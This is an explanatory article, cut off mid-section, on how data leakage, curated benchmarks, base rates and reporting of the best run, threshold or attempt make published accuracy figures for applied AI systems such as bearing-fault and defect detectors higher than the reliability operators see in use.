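# Why best-case and self-reported performance figures overstate how reliably applied AI works in use

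## What a performance figure measures and what an operator needs to know

Applied AI is the use of machine-learning systems for practical jobs such as reading X-rays, driving a taxi or spotting a pump that is about to fail. The people who build and sell these systems describe them with performance figures, such as 99% accuracy, fewer crashes than human drivers or energy bills cut by a fifth. Each figure measures performance on particular data under particular conditions. The operator, which is the organisation that installs and relies on the system, needs to know the system's deployed reliability, or how often it does its job correctly over time under the conditions at the operator's own site.

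The reported performance of an AI system tends to be higher than the performance an operator gets in use. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, could compare results on the developers' own data with results on outside data in 77 studies. Performance was 6% lower on the outside data on average, but the change ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction.

### How a test produces a score

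Most of these systems learn from examples, each of which pairs an input (such as a stretch of vibration signal) with a label that gives the right answer (such as healthy or faulty). The developer divides the examples into a training set, a validation set and a test set. An algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels in the training set. The developer then uses the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and scores the chosen version on the test set, which was not used in training or selection. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) likens training data to a student's study guide and validation data to practice tests, so the test set would be the exam.

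Test data should be kept separate from training data because a model can do well on familiar examples by memorising them. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, a paper on detecting bearing faults in rotating machines, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) explain that choosing a model by its test score also undermines the test. The choice then depends on information from the test data, so the score is no longer an unbiased estimate of performance on new cases.

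Even a clean split only estimates performance on more data of the same kind. The usual justification for relying on the test score assumes that all the examples, past and future, are independent draws from one source (i.i.d., or independent and identically distributed). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains that, under this assumption, correlations that held in training will hold again in the test, so the test score can stand in for future performance. *Lecture notes* (2026) on machine-learning theory illustrates how the assumption can fail with a dataset for telling cats from dogs that also contains pictures of toads, which come from a different source. Duplicate pictures would also break the assumption, since they are not independent. The notes call the assumption reasonable because it amounts to working with a clean, well-curated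 dataset. A theory course can stipulate such a dataset, but a factory cannot prevent unexpected inputs from reaching its system.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the standard conditions for a score to hold on new data: the model must be independent of the test data, and the samples must be i.i.d. and sufficiently numerous. An operator can ask a vendor about the model's independence and the number of samples, but nobody can check the i.i.d. condition against future cases. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) points out that the choice of split between training and test data determines which kind of generalisation the score measures. A split by date tests whether a model built on last year's data works on this year's, which a random split can't test because it mixes the two years.

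### Ninety-nine per cent of a thousand pumps

Accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right. For a yes-or-no task such as fault detection, two other rates say more. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real faults that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy cases that raise one. Accuracy blends the two in proportions that depend on the base rate *p*, the share of cases in which a fault is really present:

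accuracy = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − FPR)

Suppose a plant with 1,000 pumps is considering a vibration monitor whose vendor cites a study reporting 99% accuracy. At the plant's annual check, 20 pumps (2%) have a developing fault and 980 are healthy. A broken monitor that never raises an alarm would have a true positive rate of 0 and a false positive rate of 0. It would still be right about all 980 healthy pumps, so its accuracy would be 98%, only one percentage point below the vendor's figure.

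At 99% the monitor is wrong about ten pumps, and the operator cannot tell from the figure which ten. If all ten errors are missed faults, the monitor finds only half of the failing pumps. If all ten are false alarms, it finds every failing pump, but the operator also sends a crew to ten healthy ones.

This arithmetic is also based on the study having the plant's 2% base rate, and public fault datasets tend to have very different ones. *Explainable fault and severity classification for rolling element bearings using Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2024) used two well-known collections of machine recordings in which 96.04% and 97.49% of the samples are faulty. A classifier that calls everything faulty would be 97.49% accurate on the second collection but only 2% accurate on the plant's pumps.

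Most detectors output a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also causes more false alarms. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. AUROC depends neither on the base rate nor on any one threshold, which is why Vieira and colleagues prefer it to accuracy for comparing models. For the same reason, a maintenance manager cannot use it to work out how many alarms to expect in a week.

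When anomalies are rare, a detector with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) tested a detector on simulated jet-engine data. In one subset, the detector flagged 98% of the anomalies and raised false alarms in only 3.4% of healthy stretches of data. But anomalies made up just 0.8% of that subset, so healthy stretches outnumbered them by more than a hundred to one. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, was 0.196, which means about four in five alarms were false.

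The plant's own questions are about counts, time and money. Suppose the vendor's study scored the monitor once, on a single collection of recordings. The two lists then barely meet:

| What the plant needs to know | What the study measured |
|---|---|
| How many of the 20 failing pumps will the monitor miss? | The share of all test cases it got right, faulty and healthy together |
| How many of the 980 healthy pumps will raise an alarm? | The same share, with a false alarm and a missed fault each counting as one error |
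| Will it work as well in ten months, after repairs and a change of sensors? | Performance on one collection of recordings |
| Will it save money once the plant has paid for the system and the wasted inspections? | Nothing |

A missed fault and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. In factory inspection, a miss lets a defective part ship, while a false alarm sends a good one to scrap. *Flow Mismatching* (2026), which proposes a detector for this task, says that benchmark accuracy alone does not show that a detector is suitable for a production process.

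### What "upper bound" can mean

People who doubt a figure like the vendor's 99% often call it an upper bound. The phrase has at least three meanings in the technical literature, and they are easy to confuse.

Strictly speaking, best-case performance is the highest score any model could achieve with the information in its inputs. If some failing pumps vibrate exactly like healthy ones, a model that uses only vibration data can't avoid some mistakes. The lowest achievable error rate is called the Bayes error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates it from labels that record how uncertain each case is, and suggests using the estimate to catch suspiciously good scores.

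With simulated data, researchers can calculate exactly the highest average accuracy a classifier can reach. Vieira and colleagues simulated bearings with three features that respond to a fault. Each feature is 1.5 units higher in a faulty bearing than in a healthy one, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the three features reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√3, or about 0.58. The best cut-off is halfway between the two group means, 0.75 units or 1.30 of these smaller standard deviations from each. In a normal distribution, 90.30% of cases fall on the correct side of that cut-off, so no classifier can average more than 90.30% on new bearings. Two classifiers scored higher when the test set included bearings from the training set. This is data leakage, in which a model benefits from information that it would not have in use.

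Elsewhere "upper bound" means the best result over a range of runs or settings. In anomaly detection, a standard example is the oracle threshold. The researcher tries every alarm threshold on the test data and uses the correct answers to pick the one with the best score. *CRAFTIIF* (2026) does this with F1, a measure that combines precision and TPR, and uses the result as a diagnostic. If the detector's actual F1 is far below the oracle value, the threshold is badly set, but if the oracle value is low, no threshold will give the detector a good F1. In *NV-Tesseract-AD* (2026), the oracle F1 was 0.244, compared with 0.218 for the best of 640 combinations of settings.

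A plant could not set its alarms this way, because it would need to know in advance which pumps would fail. *Generalist Representation, Specialist Detection* (2026) warns readers not to treat its oracle-threshold scores as operational performance. An oracle score is also a maximum only under the scoring rule used to compute it. On one dataset in *CRAFTIIF*, the achieved F1 of 0.641 exceeded the oracle's 0.527 because the achieved figure was computed with a more generous scoring rule. In *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025), some models scored higher with a threshold fixed beforehand on fault-free data than with one set with the help of the test labels.

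For an operator, it is useful to define an upper-bound figure more loosely, as a result obtained under conditions at least as favourable as those the system will meet in use, such as clean recordings or machines of a familiar type. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) studies models that predict the behaviour of microfluidic devices, which handle tiny volumes of liquid, and advises against treating the error on a random split of the data as an estimate of the error in deployment. When one of its models was applied to data from a second laboratory, which also used a different buffer solution, the error rose from 16.89% to 43.05%. This kind of upper bound is not a mathematical limit, and a system can occasionally do better in use if the site has easier conditions than the test.

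### Self-reported does not mean false

A self-reported figure is one that a system's developer or seller has measured, selected and published. Outside checks are scarce. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. For 98.2% of the pairs of a model and a benchmark (a standard test), only one party had reported a score. That party was not always the developer, but readers still have no second score to compare. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Different test settings may explain some of these gaps.

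Developers have a reason to prefer high numbers. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies and listed misaligned incentives and the gaming of results among the systemic flaws of AI testing. Honest developers also produce inflated figures, through selection. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* describes researchers trying several datasets and reporting the one that suits their method, choosing the settings in which it performs best, or tuning it on the same data they later use to report its performance. Researchers also know their own method better than its rivals, and *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* notes that the resulting bias may be subconscious.

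*One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined published scores for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and similar tasks. For most of the models, the published score was higher than the median score across a range of plausible prompts. This could happen simply because developers published the prompt that worked best during development.

*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* reports that new methods beat older ones in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the papers that introduced them. In later comparisons by neutral authors, the same methods won 64.3% of the time. A method with no advantage would win 50% of the time, so the improvement was real, but the methods' creators had overstated it.

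Some self-reported figures closely match independent results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared developers' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own test results for language models released between 2023 and 2025. Most agreed closely, and it concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. This is probably helped by GPQA being a fixed test that outsiders can repeat, which they can't do with a vendor's private study of pumps. A reported figure can also be too low. In the studies collected by *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, the accuracy of one brain-scan classifier rose from 96.4% on its original data to 98.2% at an outside hospital, while the AUROC of a voice-based classifier fell from 0.98 to 0.78.

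Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as more than 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) that the underlying model suited only academic writing and was around 53% accurate when tested on other AI-generated text. Workado settled, and the FTC's final order bars it from making such claims without competent and reliable evidence.

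*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 73 claims of technical novelty in a sample of release reports for language models. The reports offered no comparison for 34 of them, but Türkoğlu adds that an untested claim may still be true. The plant should likewise treat the vendor's 99% as untested but possibly true, since no standard discount will turn it into the right number.

### Why the causes do not add up

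The plant's results can fall short of the 99% for several reasons. The test data may have been tidier than the plant's, or may have leaked into the training data. The vendor may have published the best of many runs. The plant's pumps and sensors may differ from those in the study, a problem called distribution shift. A confidence interval, the range around the 99% that shows statistical uncertainty, may account only for chance variation in the sample. Safety claims often rely on incident records compiled by the developer, and savings claims depend heavily on the scenario chosen for comparison.

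Estimating a loss for each cause and subtracting them all from the reported figure can count the same loss twice, because the causes overlap. Eriksson and colleagues likewise describe the problems in their review as deeply interlinked. Suppose the monitor has learned to recognise individual pumps instead of faults. Testing it on unfamiliar pumps might lower its accuracy by eight points, and so might moving it to another plant, where every pump is unfamiliar. Doing both would still lower its accuracy by only eight points, because both losses come from the same weakness.

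Many differences between test and site leave performance unchanged, and some improve it, according to *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022). The paper divides a change in performance among the differences behind it using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's effect over every order of introducing the factors. A confidence interval that is too narrow does not lower the score, but it makes the score look more certain than it is.

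## Curated datasets and leakage between training and test data

A curated dataset is test data that someone has selected, cleaned and labelled, so it differs from the data a system will process in use. Leakage between training and test data is a different problem that can raise scores on clean and messy data alike. A well-documented industrial case involves rolling bearings, which let a shaft turn with little friction in machines such as pumps and motors. Several universities have published vibration recordings of healthy and damaged bearings, and researchers regularly report results close to 100% on them.

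### How one bearing reaches both sides of the split

Suppose a laboratory takes 20 bearings, ten healthy and ten damaged, and records ten seconds of vibration from each. Twenty recordings are too few to train most models, so a researcher cuts each one into ten one-second segments, which gives 200 examples. The researcher randomly assigns 160 to the training set and 40 to the test set. On average, eight segments from each bearing end up in the training set and two in the test set.

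Each bearing also has its own vibration pattern, caused by small differences in manufacture and mounting that are unrelated to damage. If every training segment from bearing 7 is labeled "faulty", the model can lower its training error by associating that bearing's pattern with a fault. It then classifies bearing 7's two test segments correctly without having learned anything about damage. This shortcut doesn't work at a plant, where all the bearings are new to the model.

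How much the training and test sets share depends on the rule for dividing the recordings. Vieira and colleagues describe four:

- In a segment-wise split, pieces of one recording fall on both sides.
- In a repetition-wise split, separate recordings of one bearing under the same settings fall on both sides.
- In a condition-wise split, a bearing's recordings at one load or speed go into training and its recordings at another go into the test.
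- In a bearing-wise split, all the recordings of a bearing go to the same side.

Only the bearing-wise split measures performance on unfamiliar bearings. The condition-wise split tests at a load or speed that was absent from training, but it is less strict than it looks because part of a bearing's signature can stay the same when the load or speed changes.

Using the same bearing in training and test data doesn't always inflate a model's score. If a laboratory records a bearing while it is healthy and again after it fails, and puts only the healthy recording into training, a model that relies on the bearing's signature will misclassify the faulty recording as healthy. Vieira and colleagues don't count this as leakage, since it makes the test harder. Splitting the data by bearing can still allow leakage if, for example, every recording of a faulty bearing contains electrical interference that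 the healthy recordings lack, because the model can then detect the interference instead of the fault.

### A simulation with a known ceiling

Nobody knows the highest achievable score on real recordings, so a result of 99% does not by itself prove leakage. In the simulation by Vieira and colleagues, the highest achievable score on new bearings is known to be 90.30%. The simulated data cover 48 bearings, half of them faulty, with 40 samples from each.

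The simulation also has 48 identity features, one for each bearing. In a sample from bearing 7, the seventh identity feature is around 8 and the others are around zero, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A cut-off at 4 would misclassify such a feature only about three times in 100,000. A model that has learned which identity features belong to faulty bearings can therefore classify those bearings almost perfectly. For a bearing absent from training, the identity feature does not help, because nothing in the training data linked it to a label. The model then has only the three fault features, and it cannot score above 90.30% with those.

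Vieira and colleagues trained two standard classifiers: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a decision tree, which applies a series of cut-offs. Both scored above the ceiling on the leaked test. Logistic regression scored higher there, but the decision tree did better on new bearings once there were at least four bearings in training. An operator who compares two products on leaked scores could likewise buy the worse one.

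Training on more bearings raised the scores on new bearings and reduced the inflation from leakage. With many bearings, a model gains less from learning to identify each one and more from learning the features that all the faulty ones share.

### How often published studies share bearings

Vieira and colleagues examined how 18 papers from 2025 split their data. They drew ten at random from suitable papers in the journal *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing* and added eight from elsewhere. Eight of the 18 papers used a random split, nine used a condition-wise split, and one didn't describe its split. Seventeen reported results of 97% or higher, including five that reported 100%, and the other reported more than 94%.

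Eighteen papers is a small sample, but earlier audits also found problems. One audit of studies published between 2008 and 2020 judged that 40 of the 41 using recordings from Case Western Reserve University had designs open to this bias. *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance* calls incorrect separation of training and test data "fairly widespread" in research on bearing faults.

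*Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* identifies ten of 55 earlier works that used recordings from Paderborn University as likely to be affected by leakage and only six as addressing the problem properly, which leaves 39 in neither group. Vieira and colleagues cite this audit and an older one as evidence of splitting problems in over 90% of papers. That figure is possible only if most of the 39 count as faulty. The audits show that careful splits are rare, but the share of papers with inflated scores is less certain.

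### Changing only the test set

Several researchers have switched from a conventional split to one that puts different bearings in the training and test sets, and have seen accuracy fall from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60%. But holding some bearings back for the test also leaves fewer for training, which is likely to make the model worse, so leakage may not account for the whole fall.

Vieira and colleagues removed this ambiguity by training a neural network once and then scoring it on different test sets. They used three public datasets, from the University of Ottawa, Paderborn University and Case Western Reserve University. They measured performance by macro AUROC, the average AUROC across fault types, given here as a percentage (so 50 is chance).

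| Dataset and form of input | New bearings | Training bearings in another condition | Unused parts of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa, raw signal | 91.8 | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| Ottawa, frequencies | 74.8 | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| Paderborn, raw signal | 53.2 | 85.9 | 98.2 |
| Paderborn, frequencies | 53.3 | 92.4 | 100.0 |
| Case Western, raw signal | 66.4 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Case Western, frequencies | 62.4 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

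For Ottawa, "another condition" means a more severe fault in the same bearing, while for the other two it means a different operating condition, such as another load.

On the Paderborn frequency data, the same model was close to guessing on new bearings but scored 92.4 on familiar ones under a new operating condition. This 39-point difference comes entirely from the choice of test set. Scores on new bearings varied widely between splits, but their standard deviation of about 17 points is well below the difference. The Case Western dataset is also poorly suited to fixing the problem. It contains only one pair of healthy bearings, so any study that uses recordings of that pair for both training and testing shares bearings between the two.

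The Ottawa scores rose much less when the test included bearings also used in training. This may be because every Ottawa bearing appears in the data both healthy and damaged, so recognising a bearing doesn't reveal whether it has a fault.

These experiments held back a lot of training data to build the leaked test sets. In separate tests, Vieira and colleagues tuned their models more fully and averaged the results over 100 bearing-wise splits. The best model reached a macro AUROC of 93.1% on Ottawa. Results on Paderborn ranged from 59.5% to 80.2%, depending on the model and the form of the input. On Case Western, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) with features chosen by engineers scored 84.4%, higher than every version of the neural network.

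The Paderborn dataset has 1,360 recordings, but they come from only 17 bearings, each in a single state of health. Ottawa has only 60 recordings, but they cover 20 bearings in three states each. A typical training set therefore had 24 distinct examples of a faulty bearing in the Ottawa tests and seven in the Paderborn tests. Scores rose on both datasets when Vieira and colleagues trained on more bearings, even on Ottawa, where they kept the amount of training data roughly constant. An operator therefore learns more from the number of different machines behind a vendor's figure than from the number of recordings.

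The low Paderborn scores are open to dispute. Three other studies appear to have separated the bearings and still reported strong results, including an accuracy of 98.3% in the study that introduced the dataset. Vieira and colleagues followed the published instructions for splitting the data but could not reproduce these results.

Even the good Ottawa result would leave a maintenance crew with many false alarms to check. With the alarm threshold set to catch 90% of inner-ring faults, the average false-positive rate was 6.53%. At the plant with 980 healthy pumps, that would mean 64 false alarms in one annual check. For faults in the cage, which holds the balls apart, the false-positive rate was 46.30%.

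### Which kinds of leakage matter most

Leakage affects many other fields. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. They sort leakage into three main groups:

- The researchers did not keep training and test data fully separate.
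- The model used a feature that it should not have had, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs when the task was to predict high blood pressure.
- The test data came from a different population from the one the researchers drew conclusions about.

The 648 papers are only those in which reviewers found errors, so the count can't be turned into an error rate for science as a whole. Rates also vary widely between reviews, with one finding problems in 156 of 171 law papers and another in 3 of 15 medical papers. Kapoor and Narayanan add that such an error does not in itself make a paper's claim wrong. Correcting it does sometimes remove the main finding, however. After they corrected four prominent studies of civil war, the complex models no longer predicted civil war substantially better than logistic regression.

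A tally also gives a trivial error the same weight as a serious one. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured how much different errors raise a score, using 2,047 public tabular datasets with yes-or-no prediction tasks and a median of about 1,900 rows. Roth ran each dataset through a correct procedure and then through one with a single deliberate mistake, using the same data split and random seed for both. The difference in AUROC is the inflation caused by the mistake, though differences below about 0.3 points could be random noise. Roth identified effects on half of the datasets and confirmed them on the other half.

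Textbooks commonly warn against preparing the data before splitting it. A researcher might, for example, rescale each column using the mean and spread of the whole dataset, so that the test rows influence how the training rows are prepared. In Roth's experiments this made no measurable difference, probably because including the test rows hardly changes a column's mean in a table with 1,900 rows. Even with 50 rows, rescaling added only 0.5 points. None of the nine preparation errors that Roth tabulates raised the average AUROC by more than about 0.1 points, and a chain of several lowered it by 0.7.

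Preparation that uses the labels is riskier. Suppose an analyst replaces each pump's model number with the share of pumps of that model that failed, a technique called target encoding. If the calculation includes the test pumps, each test pump's own outcome is part of the number used to predict it. This error added 2.1 points on average in Roth's data. Using the test labels to choose the most useful columns added only 0.1 points on ordinary datasets, but 1.8 points on those with more than one column for every ten rows.

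In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment with 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets. The figures below are average changes in AUROC, in percentage points.

| Mistake | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling columns before the split | 0.0 | −0.01 |
| Target encoding with test labels | +2.1 | +2.42 |
| Choosing columns with test labels | +0.1, or +1.8 with many columns | +1.93 |
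| Copying test rows into training | +1.3 to +2.6 | +1.52 |
| Ignoring time order | +2.3 | Not tested |

The two studies introduced their mistakes differently. Sharma added columns of random noise before testing column selection and copied 20% of the test rows into training, whereas Roth's range is for 10% duplication and models that memorise easily. Both studies still found rescaling harmless, which suggests that an auditor should spend more time looking for duplicates and for any use of test labels.

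Leakage inflates scores much more in some cases than in others, and averages hide this variation. Sharma varied the number of rows per category in target encoding, using a category that had no real connection with the outcome. With about two rows per category, the false gain was 5.87 points, because each test row's label made up a large part of its own encoded value. With 50 rows, it was 0.61 points. Scores also had little room to rise on datasets where a model without leakage already scored nearly 100.

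Duplicates inflate scores more for models that easily memorise individual rows. In Roth's experiments, they inflated a decision tree's score by 1.1 points more than a logistic regression's when 5% of rows were duplicates, and by 6.4 points more at 30%. Sharma likewise found that duplicates added 2.55 points for random forests but only 0.65 for logistic regression.

Near-copies can enter a dataset without anyone duplicating a row. When faults are rare, researchers often create artificial examples by interpolating between real ones, a method called SMOTE. If they do this before splitting the data, some artificial training examples will be blends of test cases. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, measured the effect when predicting which of 7,043 telephone customers would leave. About 36% of the artificial training examples were interpolations of test customers, and the F1 score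 for departing customers rose by 13.1 points. Giving rare cases more weight in training, which creates no artificial examples, did not inflate the score comparably, even when Roy did it before the split.

For data collected over time, a random split lets the model train on later events and then predict earlier ones. Roth compared random splits with tests in which the model trained only on earlier data, keeping the training sets the same size. On 14 datasets with genuine dates, ignoring time order raised scores by 2.3 points on average, although only 57% of the datasets showed any gain. On 92 datasets of currency prices, where past patterns should be of little use, it did not inflate scores.

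When Roth made four mistakes at once, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects in 91.8% of datasets. Choosing models or random seeds by their test scores caused some of the largest inflation at typical dataset sizes.

Inflation of two or three points is far smaller than the 39 points on Paderborn, probably because it is rarely possible to tell from Roth's data which rows belong together. Most public tables no longer have their identity columns, so Roth could test the equivalent of a bearing-wise split on only one dataset, about clicks on advertisements, where having the same groups in training and test data added 1 point. Roth limits the findings to tables whose rows are independent cases. Ten segments of one vibration recording are not independent, so the small averages should not reassure an operator about machine data.

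### Curation without leakage

Even a test with no leakage can be easier than the job at the plant. Many bearing datasets contain artificial faults because waiting for real ones takes too long. The Case Western researchers used electrical discharges to make pits between 0.18 and 0.71 millimetres wide. The Paderborn dataset has 12 bearings with artificial damage and 14 damaged in accelerated wear tests. The Paderborn researchers found that models trained on the artificial faults did poorly on the wear damage. Vieira and colleagues therefore used only damage from wear, though accelerated wear may still differ from years of normal service.

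Researchers also leave out awkward cases, often for good reasons. Vieira and colleagues excluded three Paderborn bearings with damage to both rings because three were too few for training and testing, but a plant still has to monitor pumps that have two faults.

Roy's customer data show how removing ambiguous cases could raise a score. In 18 instances, some customers left and others stayed despite having identical recorded characteristics. No model can predict all of these outcomes correctly from those characteristics. Roy therefore estimates a rough accuracy ceiling of 99.74%, not far above the 99.01% in the dataset's most-cited study. Deleting the conflicting customers would remove that ceiling without improving any model. Routine cleaning can have a similar effect. Eleven customers, all new and not yet billed, had no entry for total charges. Dropping incomplete rows, which is standard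 practice, would remove them all from the test.

Labels are also more certain in a laboratory, where a researcher who has cut a pit into a bearing knows that it is faulty. When a bearing runs until it fails, someone has to decide when it stopped being healthy, and *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches* reports no consensus on how to decide this. If researchers keep only the clearly healthy and clearly failing recordings, their test omits the period when an early warning would be most valuable.

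### Image inspection after a benchmark was solved

MVTec AD, a standard curated benchmark for factory image inspection, has 5,354 images of 15 kinds of product and surface. Detectors train only on images of flawless items, then must pick out defective ones. This assumes that everyone agrees on what is flawless, but in a factory a change of specification can turn an acceptable mark into a defect. *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics to Address the Ambiguity* (2026) tests detectors under such changes, using harder, modified versions of the benchmark.

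INP-Former's creators reported that the detector achieved an AUROC of 99.7% on the MVTec AD benchmark for telling defective images from flawless ones. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, retrained it and got 99.67%, with a rounded score of 100.0% on eight of the 15 categories. The original figure was therefore accurate for that benchmark. But when scores are this close to the maximum, the benchmark can hardly distinguish a good detector from a better one.

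MVTec AD 2 is a response to this saturation. It has eight product categories, each photographed under at least four lighting conditions, and includes defects at the edges of images. Liang and Osorio Rivera retrained INP-Former on the new data and tested it on the public test images. With default settings, its average AUROC was 63.4%, where 50% is chance. Product scores ranged from 46.1% for wall plugs to 77.5% for walnuts. Changing one of the detector's main settings raised the average only to 65.8%.

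Unusual lighting explains little of the fall. Under regular lighting alone, the default detector scored only 68.2%. Underexposure lowered that by 4.0 points and overexposure raised it by 1.1, though each condition had few images. Most of the difficulty must come from the products and their defects. INP-Former might still get excellent results at a plant whose parts resemble those in MVTec AD, but other plants can't use its score of 99.7% to predict their own results.

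MVTec AD 2 also has hidden test images, which researchers can use only by submitting results to a server. The official measure for these, AU-PRO, reflects how much of each defective area the detector marks while wrongly marking no more than 5% of the defect-free pixels. In the results that Liang and Osorio Rivera compiled in November 2026, PatchCore, an older detector, led with 41.9% on the main hidden set and 35.8% on a second, mixed set. INP-Former's best scores were 37.1% and 34.0%. The detectors used different image sizes and training settings, so their order is less informative than how far they all were from a perfect score of 100%.

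The older benchmark allowed a detector to wrongly mark up to 30% of defect-free pixels as defective, a limit that the MVTec AD 2 paper considers too lenient for industrial inspection. On the new public images, INP-Former's default score was 54.9% under the old limit and 26.7% under the new one.

Some weaknesses were also present on the original MVTec AD, but the high average hid them. Liang and Osorio Rivera set an alarm threshold two standard deviations above the mean score of the flawless images. Of the 250 images with the smallest defects, only 63.6% scored above it.

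## Reporting the best run, threshold or attempt

Developers usually try different settings, random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and alarm thresholds before they publish a result. Publishing the highest test score tends to overstate how well the model works, even when the test data are realistic and each score on its own is fair.

### Why the best of several fair scores is too high

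A test score reflects both the model's true performance and its luck with the test cases. Suppose two versions of the pump monitor are each right 90% of the time, and each is equally likely to score 89% or 91% on its test. Each version's score averages 90%, so neither test is biased. The higher of the two scores is 89% only if both versions are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 91%, so the higher score averages 90.5%.

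The more runs there are, the more the best score overstates accuracy. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the best of ten equally good, independent runs is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above their mean. For ten versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90% and tested on 500 cases, the standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.34 percentage points. The expected best score is therefore 90 + 1.54 × 1.34, or about 92.1%.

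| Number of runs | Expected best score, 500 test cases | Expected best score, 5,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| 5 | 91.6% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| 100 | 93.4% | 91.1% |

Most of the excess comes from the first few runs. On the smaller test, going from 10 runs to 100 adds only 1.3 points.

Developers usually score every version on the same test cases, so the scores are not independent. An easy set of cases raises all the scores together, so they differ less from one another than independent scores would. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected gap between the best score and the average is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of ten would average 91.0% instead of 92.1%.

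A large test can contain very few faults, and the true-positive rate depends only on those. A monitor that catches 90% of faults has a 12% chance of catching all 20 in a test with 20 failing pumps (0.9 to the power of 20). Over ten independent tests of this kind, it has a 73% chance of catching every fault in at least one, and its vendor could truthfully report that result.

### How much selection adds on real data

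In Roth's experiments, selecting the best result raised scores far more than rescaling columns too early, which did no harm. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores raised AUROC by an average of 0.040 compared with picking one at random, and choosing the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045. Each of these practices raised the score on 92% of the datasets. Using the test data to decide when to stop training added 0.008.

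The seed figure may be somewhat high. In a second experiment, choosing among ten seeds added only 0.016 for random forests, and choosing among 100 added 0.026. Choosing among seeds added nothing for logistic regression, which produces the same model whatever the seed.

Roth also repeated the comparison on samples of different sizes:

| Rows of data | Gain from choosing a configuration by test score | Gain from choosing the best seed |
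|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.115 | +0.137 |
| 200 | +0.068 | +0.084 |
| 1,000 | +0.048 | +0.056 |
| 2,000 | +0.053 | +0.059 |
| 5,000 | +0.036 | +0.007 |
| 10,000 | +0.039 | +0.005 |

Seeds differ mainly by luck, which matters less in a large test, but configurations can also differ in quality. With 100,000 rows, choosing among configurations still gained 0.035, and Roth attributes almost all of that to some models being better than others. That part of the gain would carry over to new data of the same kind. At around 1,900 rows, the median size in the study, Roth estimates that about 90% of the gain is luck, assuming that seeds differ only by luck.

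The seed effect falls sharply between 2,000 and 5,000 rows, but the two largest sizes use a different group of datasets, because only 152 had enough rows. If luck shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as Roth assumes, the effect should have fallen only from 0.059 to about 0.037. The change of datasets may explain some of the additional fall, so 5,000 rows is not a safe cut-off for other data.

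Developers can also choose the measure that makes their model look best. Roth compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 datasets using six common measures, and the winner depended on the measure in 31% of the datasets.

### Keeping the choice out of the score

Nested cross-validation lets a researcher choose between models without inflating the final score. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and rotates until each part has served as the test. Running ten configurations this way and reporting the best average would still reward luck. The nested version adds an inner round of testing for the choice:

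1. Set one of the five parts aside.
2. Run a separate cross-validation within the other four parts, and use its scores to choose a configuration.
3. Retrain the chosen configuration on all four parts, and score it once on the part set aside.
4. Repeat this with each of the other parts set aside in turn, and average the five scores.

The data used to calculate each final score are not used to choose the configuration being scored. Different rounds may choose different configurations, so the average score describes the whole procedure of choosing and training a model. The main drawback is computing time. With ten configurations and five inner parts, the nested version takes 255 training runs, compared with 50 for the ordinary one.

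A developer with plenty of data can instead set aside one test set and use it only to score the final model. Neither method works if the developer keeps changing the model and rescoring it until the result looks good. For vibration data, all recordings of a bearing also have to stay in the same part, in both the inner and outer rounds, to prevent the leakage described earlier.

### Thresholds chosen with the answers

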